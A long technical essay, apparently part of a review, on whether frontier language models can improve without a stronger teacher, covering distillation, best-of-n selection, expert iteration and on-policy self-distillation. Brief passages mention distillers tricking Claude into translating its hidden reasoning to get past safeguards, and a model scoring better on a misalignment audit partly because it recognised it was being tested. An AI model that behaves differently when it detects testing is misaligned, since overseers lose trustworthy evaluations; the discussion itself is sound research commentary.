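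The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* describes a rumour that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the strongest models in the world in 2024, had learned from text written by Opus 3.5, a larger model that Anthropic hadn't released. In January 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no "larger or more expensive model" had played any part in Sonnet's training. This wording rules out using a larger model to judge Sonnet's outputs as well as to write its training text. He called Sonnet a mid-sized model that had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If he is right, a company could reach the frontier in 2024 without a larger teacher.

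Amodei wrote in the same essay that AI companies use their spare chips partly to train larger models that "are not yet ready" or that take several attempts to get right. This is a reason for caution about such rumours, because a company can have a large model for months without it being good enough to teach other models. The denial covers only one model, which Anthropic trained in early 2024, and the company could have changed its methods since.

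Outsiders' guesses are the weakest evidence. In a discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a commenter suggests that Opus 4.8 might have gained from distillation during pretraining, with Anthropic's larger Mythos 5 as the teacher. He bases this on published losses, estimated costs and prices, and also offers other explanations. Another online discussion, *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, considers whether a Mythos model taught Opus 4.7. It quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above the trend set by earlier Claude models, which is within the margin of error. A strong new teacher might have been expected to raise the score well above that trend, but the commenter notes that Opus 4.7 might have fallen below it without one, so the score doesn't show whether a Mythos model taught it.

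### Unreleased models in late 2026

In late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of models that the public couldn't use. They did this as part of a debate about slowing AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, and disclosed OpenAI's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's figures and some objections. (Pachocki and Kaplan are the chief scientists of the two companies.)

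The table shows the end of Anthropic's series, as given in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the charts. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. The press report dates the release of Fable 5.2 to September, but the table uses 9 November, the date Anthropic announced the release in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

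| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5, released | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2, released | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Two of the three internal models score higher than Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. One of them dates from September, so Anthropic already had a more capable model when it released Fable 5.2 in November. The other, from November, leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points. Fable's score rose by 9.5 points between June and November, so at that pace the lead equals three or four months of progress.

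OpenAI's gap looks similar. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI measured 13 models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right token. Raschka (2026) gives a worked example in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model has 0.732, which means the probability given to a typical right token rises from about 46.7% to 48.1%. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.156 a year in 2026, about seven times faster than before, so the difference equals a little over two months of progress at that rate. The 0.732 can't be compared with the other company's 0.225 because the two companies measured loss on different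 text.

These figures settle premise 1 for Fable 5.2, since they show that its developer had a better model. They don't show that the developer used the better model to teach it. Companies need time to test and finish a model before releasing it, so they nearly always have a newer one in house, and the newer model may have arrived too late to help. Neither set of figures gives the size of the internal models.

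A low pretraining loss also doesn't guarantee a better teacher. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had a loss of 0.876, clearly better than the 0.902 of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. But it scores only 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3. Kaplan uses this comparison to argue that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A developer might therefore be better off copying GPT-4.5 in pretraining but using o3 to teach mathematics.

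### Who taught the largest model?

If a company's best model taught its second best, that would explain how the second-best model was trained, but not the best one. If a larger, secret model taught the best one, the secret model would need explaining in turn. This chain has to end, because every company has a largest model and a strongest one. The strongest has no stronger model in house to learn from, so premise 1 is true of it.

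Behemoth is the best-documented example of a model in that position. Meta threw away 95% of the candidate fine-tuning data (compared with about half for the smaller models), fine-tuned Behemoth lightly on the remaining example answers, and then trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning. Meta had Behemoth attempt each problem several times to see which were hard for it, dropped problems that produced no learning signal, and moved to harder ones as the model improved. In this account, the model's own successes and failures determined what it practised, and Meta mentions no stronger model. Meta had reported a year earlier that training its previous largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, on its own answers didn't help, so it had some reason to look beyond plain imitation.

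The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July The New York Times reported that leaders of the company's new AI laboratory had discussed abandoning it. The lack of a stronger teacher may have contributed to these difficulties, but so may many other problems that arise with a two-trillion-parameter model. The case does show that a model can be used as a teacher without ever becoming a product, since Behemoth's student, Maverick, was already available for anyone to download.

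OpenAI's published losses are better evidence that a model can go beyond its predecessors without a stronger teacher. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scores 142.5. The improvement therefore came after pretraining, and Kaplan credits reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training. A secret teacher could have helped with any one of these models, but it would have had to improve by some route of its own and stay ahead of its students for years.

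Teaching also doesn't always have to go from a larger model to a smaller one. Busbridge and colleagues found that some students predicted text better than their teachers, which can happen when the student is the more capable learner. A company might use a large model to teach a small one, improve the small one further by reinforcement learning, and then use it to write training text for the next large model. Each teacher could be better than its student only at the time, or only at the subject being taught, without any model staying ahead permanently. No company has published a full history of this kind, so this account of how frontier models improve is plausible but unconfirmed.

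A safety method that needs a stronger teacher could work well on every model a company sells and still be useless for its strongest internal model. Outsiders would see only the successes. Companies also use these internal models. Anthropic says that the one with the lowest loss is the strongest it now uses internally, and Kaplan's post supports keeping each new internal model away from AI research for some days while evaluators test it, a delay that would be unnecessary if such models were idle. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give outside evaluators access to unreleased models, which would help to show whether good behaviour extends to the strongest ones.

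There is some encouraging evidence that larger models might behave better. Kaplan reports scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, with lower scores meaning less misaligned behaviour. The scores fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that trend continues, the largest model has the least need of a teacher for its conduct and would make a good teacher for the rest. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may account for some of its better score. A stronger base model also doesn't remove the risk of bad training. Kaplan notes that Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and warns that heavy training on a task with a badly designed reward can make a model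 behave worse.

### Learning from a rival

A developer's strongest model has no better model in house to learn from, but it might learn from a rival's model where that model is ahead. On Anthropic's index, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2 and about ten below Anthropic's best internal model. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the true gaps may be smaller. Still, Anthropic is unlikely to learn much overall from any public OpenAI model. But as Amodei notes, such scores are crude averages that leave out models' particular strengths, so a company can lead overall and still want a rival's help with, say, chemistry or graphic design.

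The rival's customers get much less than its own researchers do. They buy text through an interface, usually without the full token probabilities, so they usually can't use on-policy distillation. They also rarely see all of a reasoning model's working, which companies tend to hide or summarize, partly because it is so useful for training.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's test of how useful a model's full reasoning is to imitators. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and students trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the imitators' scores by 8.6 points. We can't tell how much the summaries taught without the students' score before training, but 71.8% suggests that a determined imitator can still learn plenty from them, or that the students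 were already good.

Contracts are a further obstacle, since the large American companies generally forbid customers to train competing models on their output. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is twenty times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new defences have cut the data illicit distillers obtain by about 90 to 99%, though this is an early estimate and would omit distillers who have escaped detection. The company limits who can read or edit a model's earlier reasoning, and it runs classifiers that catch tricks like asking Claude to translate its reasoning into another language. It says it has closed tens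 of thousands of accounts and given up meaningful revenue, since illicit distillers pay for their use of the model.

It is also unclear how much rivals' models have contributed to anyone's progress. Anthropic says that distillation has done a lot to help foreign laboratories keep up with American ones. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. Both are about companies that are catching up. A company already at the frontier has less to gain from distillation, and it also has its reputation and legal risk to consider. Microsoft AI advertised that its reasoning model was trained without distillation from other companies' models, which suggests that it expected customers or competitors to ask about it.

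Conduct may transfer especially badly between companies. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That seems to conflict with the experience of academics, whose small models pick up a chatbot's manners along with its answers. The difference may come from the training data. An imitator that collects only solutions to programming problems gets few examples of Claude refusing anything, and classifiers that run alongside a model don't appear in its text. A frontier developer that trained its model on a rival's mathematical solutions would still have to teach it how to behave.

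Developers can at least learn from a rival's model that something can be done. When OpenAI released o1, users could see its answers but not its reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 followed within months, and Amodei judged that it essentially replicated o1, at a similar scale and with similar results. He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Even without distillation, DeepSeek's researchers would have known from o1's published scores that long reasoning could improve results, which OpenAI had to discover for itself.

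## The same model with more computation

A developer can let its strongest model use far more computation on a training question than it would in normal use, then train the model to reach the improved result in one quick attempt. This works only if the extra computation changes the answers, because a model trained on its own ordinary answers gains nothing and may get worse.

### Copying its own answers

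Meta ran into this problem with Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters became significantly better at programming when they trained on data from a larger, more capable model. But in initial experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own data was "not helpful (and can even degrade performance)". The report gives no scores for these experiments, which covered only programming. Meta then ran the generated programs and trained only on those that passed its checks.

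The result is what the mathematics would predict. Suppose a developer draws an answer $y$, which the model gives with probability $p(y)$, and then adjusts the model to raise $\log p(y)$. Averaged over all possible answers, the adjustment is

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. ($\nabla$ stands for the change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest.) A real batch of answers is a random sample, so it pushes the model slightly in some arbitrary direction, and over many batches these pushes can do damage.

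Nakamura and colleagues ran the process for three rounds with OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text is public. In each round, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. When the models wrote from an empty prompt, the smaller one's average over six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6 and the larger one's from 65.3 to 63.6. The averages also fell when the models were given a few words of real text to continue. The researchers also sorted the smaller model's text by how predictable it was to that model, and trained on only one part. At best, this kept the model's average at its starting level.

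As a control, they trained the models on a billion tokens of real text. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6 with one corpus and 66.3 with another, so the training settings probably didn't cause the problem. The larger model stayed at about 65, which makes the control less convincing for that size. The quality of the text seems the most likely explanation. When GPT-4o compared samples as training material, it chose the original corpus over the smaller model's text 86% of the time after one round and 98% after three.

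Neither failure rules out learning from a model's own output, since no extra computation went into the text before the models were trained on it. For much of Llama 3's fine-tuning data, Meta had its latest model write between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. Meta kept this method, even though it also used the model's own answers.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. Suppose no two answers tie, and let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that the judge ranks below a given answer, so that the median answer has $u = 0.5$. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Its density is therefore $n u^{n-1}$, and best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of each answer by this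 amount. With $n = 16$, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, and a median answer becomes about 1/2,000 as likely.

The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of that multiplier:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The win rate is how often the selected answer beats one fresh answer from the original model. Each of the $n + 1$ answers involved is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the selected one with probability $n/(n+1)$.

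| Answers drawn | KL divergence from the original model | Win rate against one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 66.7% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94.1% |
| 256 | 4.55 nats | 99.6% |

Going from 16 answers to 256 takes 16 times the computation and adds 5.5 percentage points. Even with 256 answers, the divergence is about 6.6 bits for a whole answer of any length, which is small compared with what a stronger teacher's token-by-token feedback can supply.

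These win rates are based on the judge's own scores. A judge that only counted words would yield the same 99.6%, and the method would select the longest answers. The formulas therefore show how well the selected answers score with the judge, and a large $n$ can be harmful if the judge is flawed.

With a given judge, it is hard to do better than best-of-n sampling. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) worked out the highest win rate any method could achieve at each level of divergence from the original model. Best-of-n sampling is never more than one percentage point below it.

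### Making the selected answer the usual one

Generating 16 answers to every customer's question would be expensive, so developers want a model that gives the selected answer the first time. The obvious way to get one is to fine-tune the model on the selected answers. Gui and colleagues tried this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on dialogues and summaries of online posts. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and an existing reward model ranked them. Fine-tuning on the top-ranked answers alone improved the model only marginally.

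Training the model to tell the best answer from the worst made much better use of the same samples, but it left a loophole. The model could lower the probability of both answers, as long as the worse one's fell further, and it tended to shift the freed probability to very long answers. BoNBoN, the researchers' own method, closes the loophole by combining the two kinds of training. The formula for best-of-n sampling also fixes how far to separate the two answers. On average, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities should grow by

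$$(n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right),$$

which is about 18 for $n = 8$. Rival methods that reached similar win rates nearly doubled the average length of the answers, while BoNBoN changed it much less.

In one example, a user asked for a list of dirty words. The original model replied "how about this?", and the BoNBoN version declined. If a model declines such requests only sometimes, selection can make declining a habit without a better-behaved model to copy. But someone still has to build a preference for declining into the judge. In this experiment, the same reward model ranked the training answers and measured the final win rates, so the results show that the student learned the judge's choices well, but not whether people would have agreed with them.

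*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, repeats the process. If a model gives the best of $n$ answers, picking the best of $n$ from that model amounts to picking the best of $n^2$ from the original. Ten rounds of best-of-two would equal best-of-1,024 if the model imitated each round's choices perfectly. In practice, a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions repeatedly generates two answers, and the model learns from the better one. Training reduces a mixture of both directions of the KL divergence, because one direction alone tends to spread the model's probability too widely and the other tends to narrow it too much.

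On a summarisation task, scores soon levelled off when the target was a fixed best-of-4, 8 or 16, but kept rising when the target was updated along with the model. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's small open models, BOND achieved higher rewards than ordinary reinforcement learning did at any of four settings, for the same divergence from the original model. Google used BOND in several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

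So a frontier company has found it worthwhile to train a model on a selection of its own answers. BOND replaces a teacher that writes better answers, but it still depends on a large, separately trained reward model to choose among Gemma's answers. Gemma is also much weaker than Google's best models.

### Finding a right answer and choosing it

A judge can only choose among the answers it gets. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 attempts contain at least one correct answer with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Even then, the judge has to recognise the correct answer among the 99 or so wrong ones.

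Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, can sometimes do this without a judge. Suppose a model gets the right number 40% of the time, and no wrong number appears more than 10% of the time. With 100 attempts, the right number will almost certainly win. But if the model is right 1% of the time and gives one particular wrong number 5% of the time, voting will usually pick a wrong number, and more attempts make this more likely. Voting helps when the right answer is already the model's most common one, so it can't pick out a rare insight. It also needs short answers that a program can compare, which excludes essays and most proofs.

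If the developer already knows the answers to its training problems, it can have the model attempt each one several times, discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer, fine-tune on the rest and start again with the improved model. This is called expert iteration. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with ten attempts at each training problem. They also compared sources of solutions for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters.

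| Source of 2,000 training solutions | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| The model itself, unfiltered | 45.1% | 71.6% |
| The model itself, correct answers only | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, correct answers only | 54.0% | 83.8% |
| People | 45.5% | 83.0% |

The student scored only 1.5 points higher when trained on the larger model's solutions than when trained on its own, a difference of seven or eight questions on a 500-question test. With 4,000 solutions, its own worked slightly better. Once the researchers had filtered out wrong answers, the stronger teacher added almost nothing. Kajitsuka and colleagues likewise found, for other models, that stronger teachers help mainly because they solve more problems.

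A single round with 6,000 solutions also raised a larger model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, from 78.6% to 91.5%. Meta got a much worse result when it trained its largest model on programming data that the model had generated itself. The tasks differ, but filtering probably explains more of the gap, since Gemma-2-2B also gained little from unfiltered answers.

Expert iteration is biased towards easy problems, because a model produces few usable solutions to hard ones. Meta saw a similar effect when it kept only programming answers that an earlier version of Llama 3 had given a perfect score. Benchmark results got worse at first, mainly because the filter had removed too many examples with difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

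### Longer reasoning and search

Extra computation can also go into one long attempt. A reasoning model often solves problems that it would get wrong if it answered at once, and the developer can train on the successful reasoning. But there may be a limit to how far training can shorten that reasoning. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, cite theoretical results showing that a network can't always compress a long chain of steps into an immediate answer. A model that learns from its own long reasoning therefore tends to keep reasoning at length in use, and the customer pays for some of the extra computation every time. Training on an answer chosen from several separate attempts doesn't face the same obstacle.

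The model can also check and revise its own answer, but this can make the answer worse if the checking is unreliable. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) reports this problem with Self-Refine, a method in which one model writes, criticises and rewrites an answer. GPT-3.5's overall accuracy across nine benchmarks was 52.2% after two rounds, 50.4% after three and 51.6% after four. On one benchmark, it fell from 53.7% to 22.1%. A developer who trained on the later revisions would often be teaching the model to turn correct answers into wrong ones.

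The results are better when the final revision is checked against a known answer. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model that revises its answers in response to a verifying model's comments and earns a reward only if its last version is correct. Its first attempts improved too, and stayed better without the verifying model, even though it could have learned to write careless first drafts and rely on the comments.

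The clearest success of this approach is in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used a neural network that suggested moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search used the network to explore many possible continuations, focusing on the promising ones. The frequency with which the search tried each move was a better guide to good play than the network's initial suggestions. DeepMind trained the network to predict those frequencies and the eventual winner, then ran the search again with the improved network. The program learned without human games or a stronger player to copy.

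AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a full set of target probabilities at every move, which is more detailed feedback than a language model gets from best-of-n sampling. This shows that extra computation can, in the right setting, replace a teacher's step-by-step feedback as well as its better answers. But Go has exact rules, a modest number of legal moves and a definite winner, and a partly finished argument is much harder to score than a Go position. DeepSeek dropped tree search when developing R1, but Meta used it, guided by models trained to score individual steps, to find solutions to harder mathematics problems for Llama 3.

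Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a version for questions that no rules can settle. In iterated amplification, which he described with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei in 2018, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model and combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to produce the combined answer directly, which gives the person better assistants for harder questions. If each question splits into ten, a model that has been through three perfect rounds of training can answer in one call what would have taken a thousand calls to the original.

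Sessa and colleagues say that BOND incorporates the same principles, with repeated sampling and comparison as the amplifying step. Christiano's proposal is more ambitious in one respect, because no single attempt by the original model has to contain the right answer. A model that couldn't review a long contract in one attempt might still assess each clause, and a person could combine the results. The method is also meant to keep the model aligned without a stronger supervisor, by leaving a person in charge of how the answers fit together.

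This method depends on whether difficult questions can be split into parts that someone can answer separately. That seems plausible for reviewing a contract, but less so for having an original idea in mathematics. Errors also accumulate. If each of ten replies has a 95% chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. The 2018 experiments used simple algorithmic tasks that split neatly, so they left both problems largely untested.

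### Sharpening

It is less obvious why a model should improve when it has no known answers to check against and no judge but itself. Huang and colleagues note that self-training can't give a model information it doesn't already contain. They suggest it makes existing knowledge easier to reach, which they call sharpening. A model can be better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, and training can narrow that gap.

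They study a very simple form of recognition, the probability that the model assigns to an entire answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it divides its probability equally among four continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 15%. After B, it picks one continuation 90% of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always takes the most likely next token will start with A and miss the most likely complete answer. Sampling several complete answers and keeping the most likely one would usually find it.

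The researchers drew 50 answers from each of several models and kept the most likely one. For every model, this worked better on at least one task than always taking the most likely next token. They then fine-tuned two of the models on answers chosen this way. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% relative to its starting score on a set of competition mathematics problems, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

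Choosing answers by probability sometimes made the results worse. Shorter answers tend to have higher probabilities because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together, and on GSM8K one GPT-3.5 model ended up with short answers that skipped the reasoning. A weak model's probabilities could also be a poor guide to which answers were right.

Sharpening can also require many samples. If the model gives its favourite answer with probability $p$, the developer needs about $1/p$ attempts to see it once, and Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the total number of samples has to grow in proportion to $1/p$. They show that reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this growth, but only under further assumptions about the model. In their experiments, nearly every model produced a correct answer to most questions at least once in 50 attempts, but several of the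 tasks were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where 50 random guesses would nearly always include the right answer.

If sharpening is the right account, a model should get better on its first attempt without solving many problems it couldn't solve before. Costello and colleagues' results mostly fit this. Over four rounds, Gemma-2-2B's score on a single attempt rose from 41.9% to 57.6%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 20 attempts rose from 76% to 83% in the first round, then stayed there. The researchers describe this as a possible loss of diversity, in which the model settles on its most reliable kinds of solution. That may be a good trade for a product, but it is a drawback for training, because a model that keeps trying the same approach produces fewer new solutions to select from in the next round.

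### What repeated rounds add

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model can get over several rounds when it has to check its own work. The task was to work out which people in a puzzle always lie and which always tell the truth. One copy of Google's Gemma 3 wrote solutions, and another judged each of them several times. The researchers kept the solutions on which the verdicts largely agreed and trained the model to prefer those it had accepted to those it had rejected. Training used puzzles with two or three people, and the tests had up to eight.

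The version with four billion parameters improved from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round and to 43.3% in the second. The third round raised the score to 44.1% with the best of four settings for how strongly the verdicts had to agree, while the other three lowered it to between 40.4% and 42.6%. A developer without known answers would have had trouble telling which setting to use. When the researchers used the correct answers in the third round instead, the score rose to 52.6%. Evidently, the model could still improve a lot on these puzzles, but its own verdicts were no longer good enough to learn from.

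Larger models were better at teaching themselves. In another version of the experiment, the model revised solutions it had judged wrong, and the researchers trained it on the pairs of original and revised solutions in which it judged the revision right. The table compares one round of this training with one round that used correct answers instead of the model's judgments.

| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts, with revision | Correct answers | Share of the gain from correct answers |
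|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% | None |
| 4 billion parameters | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| 12 billion parameters | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

If this trend continues, frontier models could learn a great deal from their own verdicts. *Before you &lt;think&gt;, monitor* (2025) cites some independent support for the trend, a finding by Song and colleagues that the gap between verifying and generating grows with the computation used in pretraining. It also cites a less hopeful finding by Luo and colleagues that models that start with a poor line of reasoning lose nearly 20% in performance and recover little of it by checking afterwards.

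The puzzles are also unusually easy to check, since a solver can compare a proposed solution with each statement. Qi and colleagues got much smaller gains from a single round of self-checking on a broad collection of reasoning problems, some of which asked for proofs or scientific explanations. The four-billion-parameter model improved by 1.6 points on a standard set of mathematics problems and fell by 0.2 points on GSM8K. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one. They couldn't confirm this because the training problems had no answers that a program could check.

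## The same model with more information

Qi and colleagues' puzzle-solving model improved more with correct answers than with its own verdicts, but the researchers used the answers only to mark its attempts. A developer can also show a solution to a copy of the model and use that copy to teach the original token by token. An error message, a hint or a list of principles about how to behave can take the place of the solution.

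### Learning from a worked solution

Three research groups published versions of this method, called on-policy self-distillation, in January 2026. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, applied it to mathematics. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student reads a problem $x$ and writes an answer $y$.
2. The developer gives a copy of the original model the same problem, a worked solution $s$ and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way.
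3. The copy writes nothing. The developer feeds it the student's answer and records the probability it gives to every possible token at each position.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's, while the copy stays as it was.

If $p_0$ is the original model, $p$ is the student and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$, training reduces

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, s, y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

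Suppose the problem is to differentiate $3x^2+2x-5$, and the student has written "6x +". For the next token, the student gives "2" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4. The copy, which has seen the solution, gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence at this position is about 0.33 nats. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, shows that training changes each token's score in proportion to the gap between the student's and the copy's probabilities for that token. Here, training raises the score of "2" and lowers the score of "5" by equal amounts.

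Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 problems and tested them on three school mathematics contests, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The table gives average scores, with those for GRPO taken from its best checkpoint.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO | Self-distillation, best checkpoint | Self-distillation, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
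| 1.7 billion parameters | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 43.4 | 42.5 |
| 4 billion parameters | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 63.4 |

Only the smallest model improved by much. For the others, the advantage over GRPO depends on picking the best checkpoint. Self-distillation used far less text, with one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. It is less clear that self-distillation saves time. Robert and Qader cite a measurement in which, at an equal budget, each step took 20.6 seconds with self-distillation and 11.2 seconds with GRPO.

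The worked solutions came from a more powerful model, so the experiment removes the stronger teacher from the training loop but still uses its answers. A frontier developer would have to get solutions from people or from its own model's successful attempts.

### Error messages, demonstrations and hints

Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher information that didn't have to come from a stronger model. When the student's program failed, the teacher saw the error message, such as a division by zero, with the line number and the input that caused it. If another of the student's attempts at the same problem had passed, the teacher saw that program too. On LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method, compared with 41.2% with GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. On science questions and tool use, where there were no error messages, the teacher saw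 only the student's own successful attempts. The average score on these tasks was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

Error messages can also help a model learn when all its attempts at a problem fail, a case in which GRPO provides no learning signal. The researchers tested this on programming problems so hard that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving one in 64 attempts. When they trained the model on the errors from one problem at a time, it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling took.

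A demonstration can make a model much better at the task it demonstrates. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose the right call to a software tool. It succeeded 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with a demonstration that contained a correct response to the same request. Having that response makes the 100% less impressive, but the researchers also read 50 explanations the model wrote after seeing a demonstration and found valid reasoning in all of them.

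The informed model also stayed fairly close to the original, diverging by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Large changes to a model tend to damage its other skills. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three tasks in sequence, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills and ordinary fine-tuning did not. A frontier model has many skills to preserve, so self-distillation could be useful even if it teaches each new task no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

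In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) took their hints from a stronger model, DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, to study how to learn from a model whose developer shows its actions but hides its reasoning. The hints were the stronger model's full tool calls, the names of the tools alone, or a summary written by the model being trained. They found that weaker models often can't use such hints effectively, so they trained the informed and uninformed versions together, with shared parameters. On travel planning and customer service tasks, this outperformed fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when the fine-tuning data included DeepSeek's full reasoning. A company could use the method to learn from a rival's model, but only if that model were better at the task.

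*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a commercial example from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor's model sometimes tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on. One such mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools are available. With the hint, the model gives a lower probability to the missing tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Cursor then trains the model to move towards those probabilities when it doesn't have the hint. This training applies only to that turn and runs alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

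Cursor also used this method for coding style and for how the model communicates with users. Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, a large open model from Moonshot, so the method is practical for models much larger than academics usually train. But Cursor doesn't report how much of the improvement came from the hints.

### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Extra information can make a teacher perfect without giving the student anything to learn. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves this with an example in which the student writes a string of $T$ bits, choosing each by tossing a fair coin. The string is correct if all its bits are the same, so with three bits the correct answers are 000 and 111. The student succeeds with probability $2/2^T$, which is 25% for three bits and about 0.2% for ten.

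The teacher sees the student's complete answer and, at every position, puts all its probability on that answer's last bit. If the student wrote 011, the teacher would write 111 if it used these probabilities to write its own answer, and 111 is correct. The teacher's answer would be correct whatever the student wrote.

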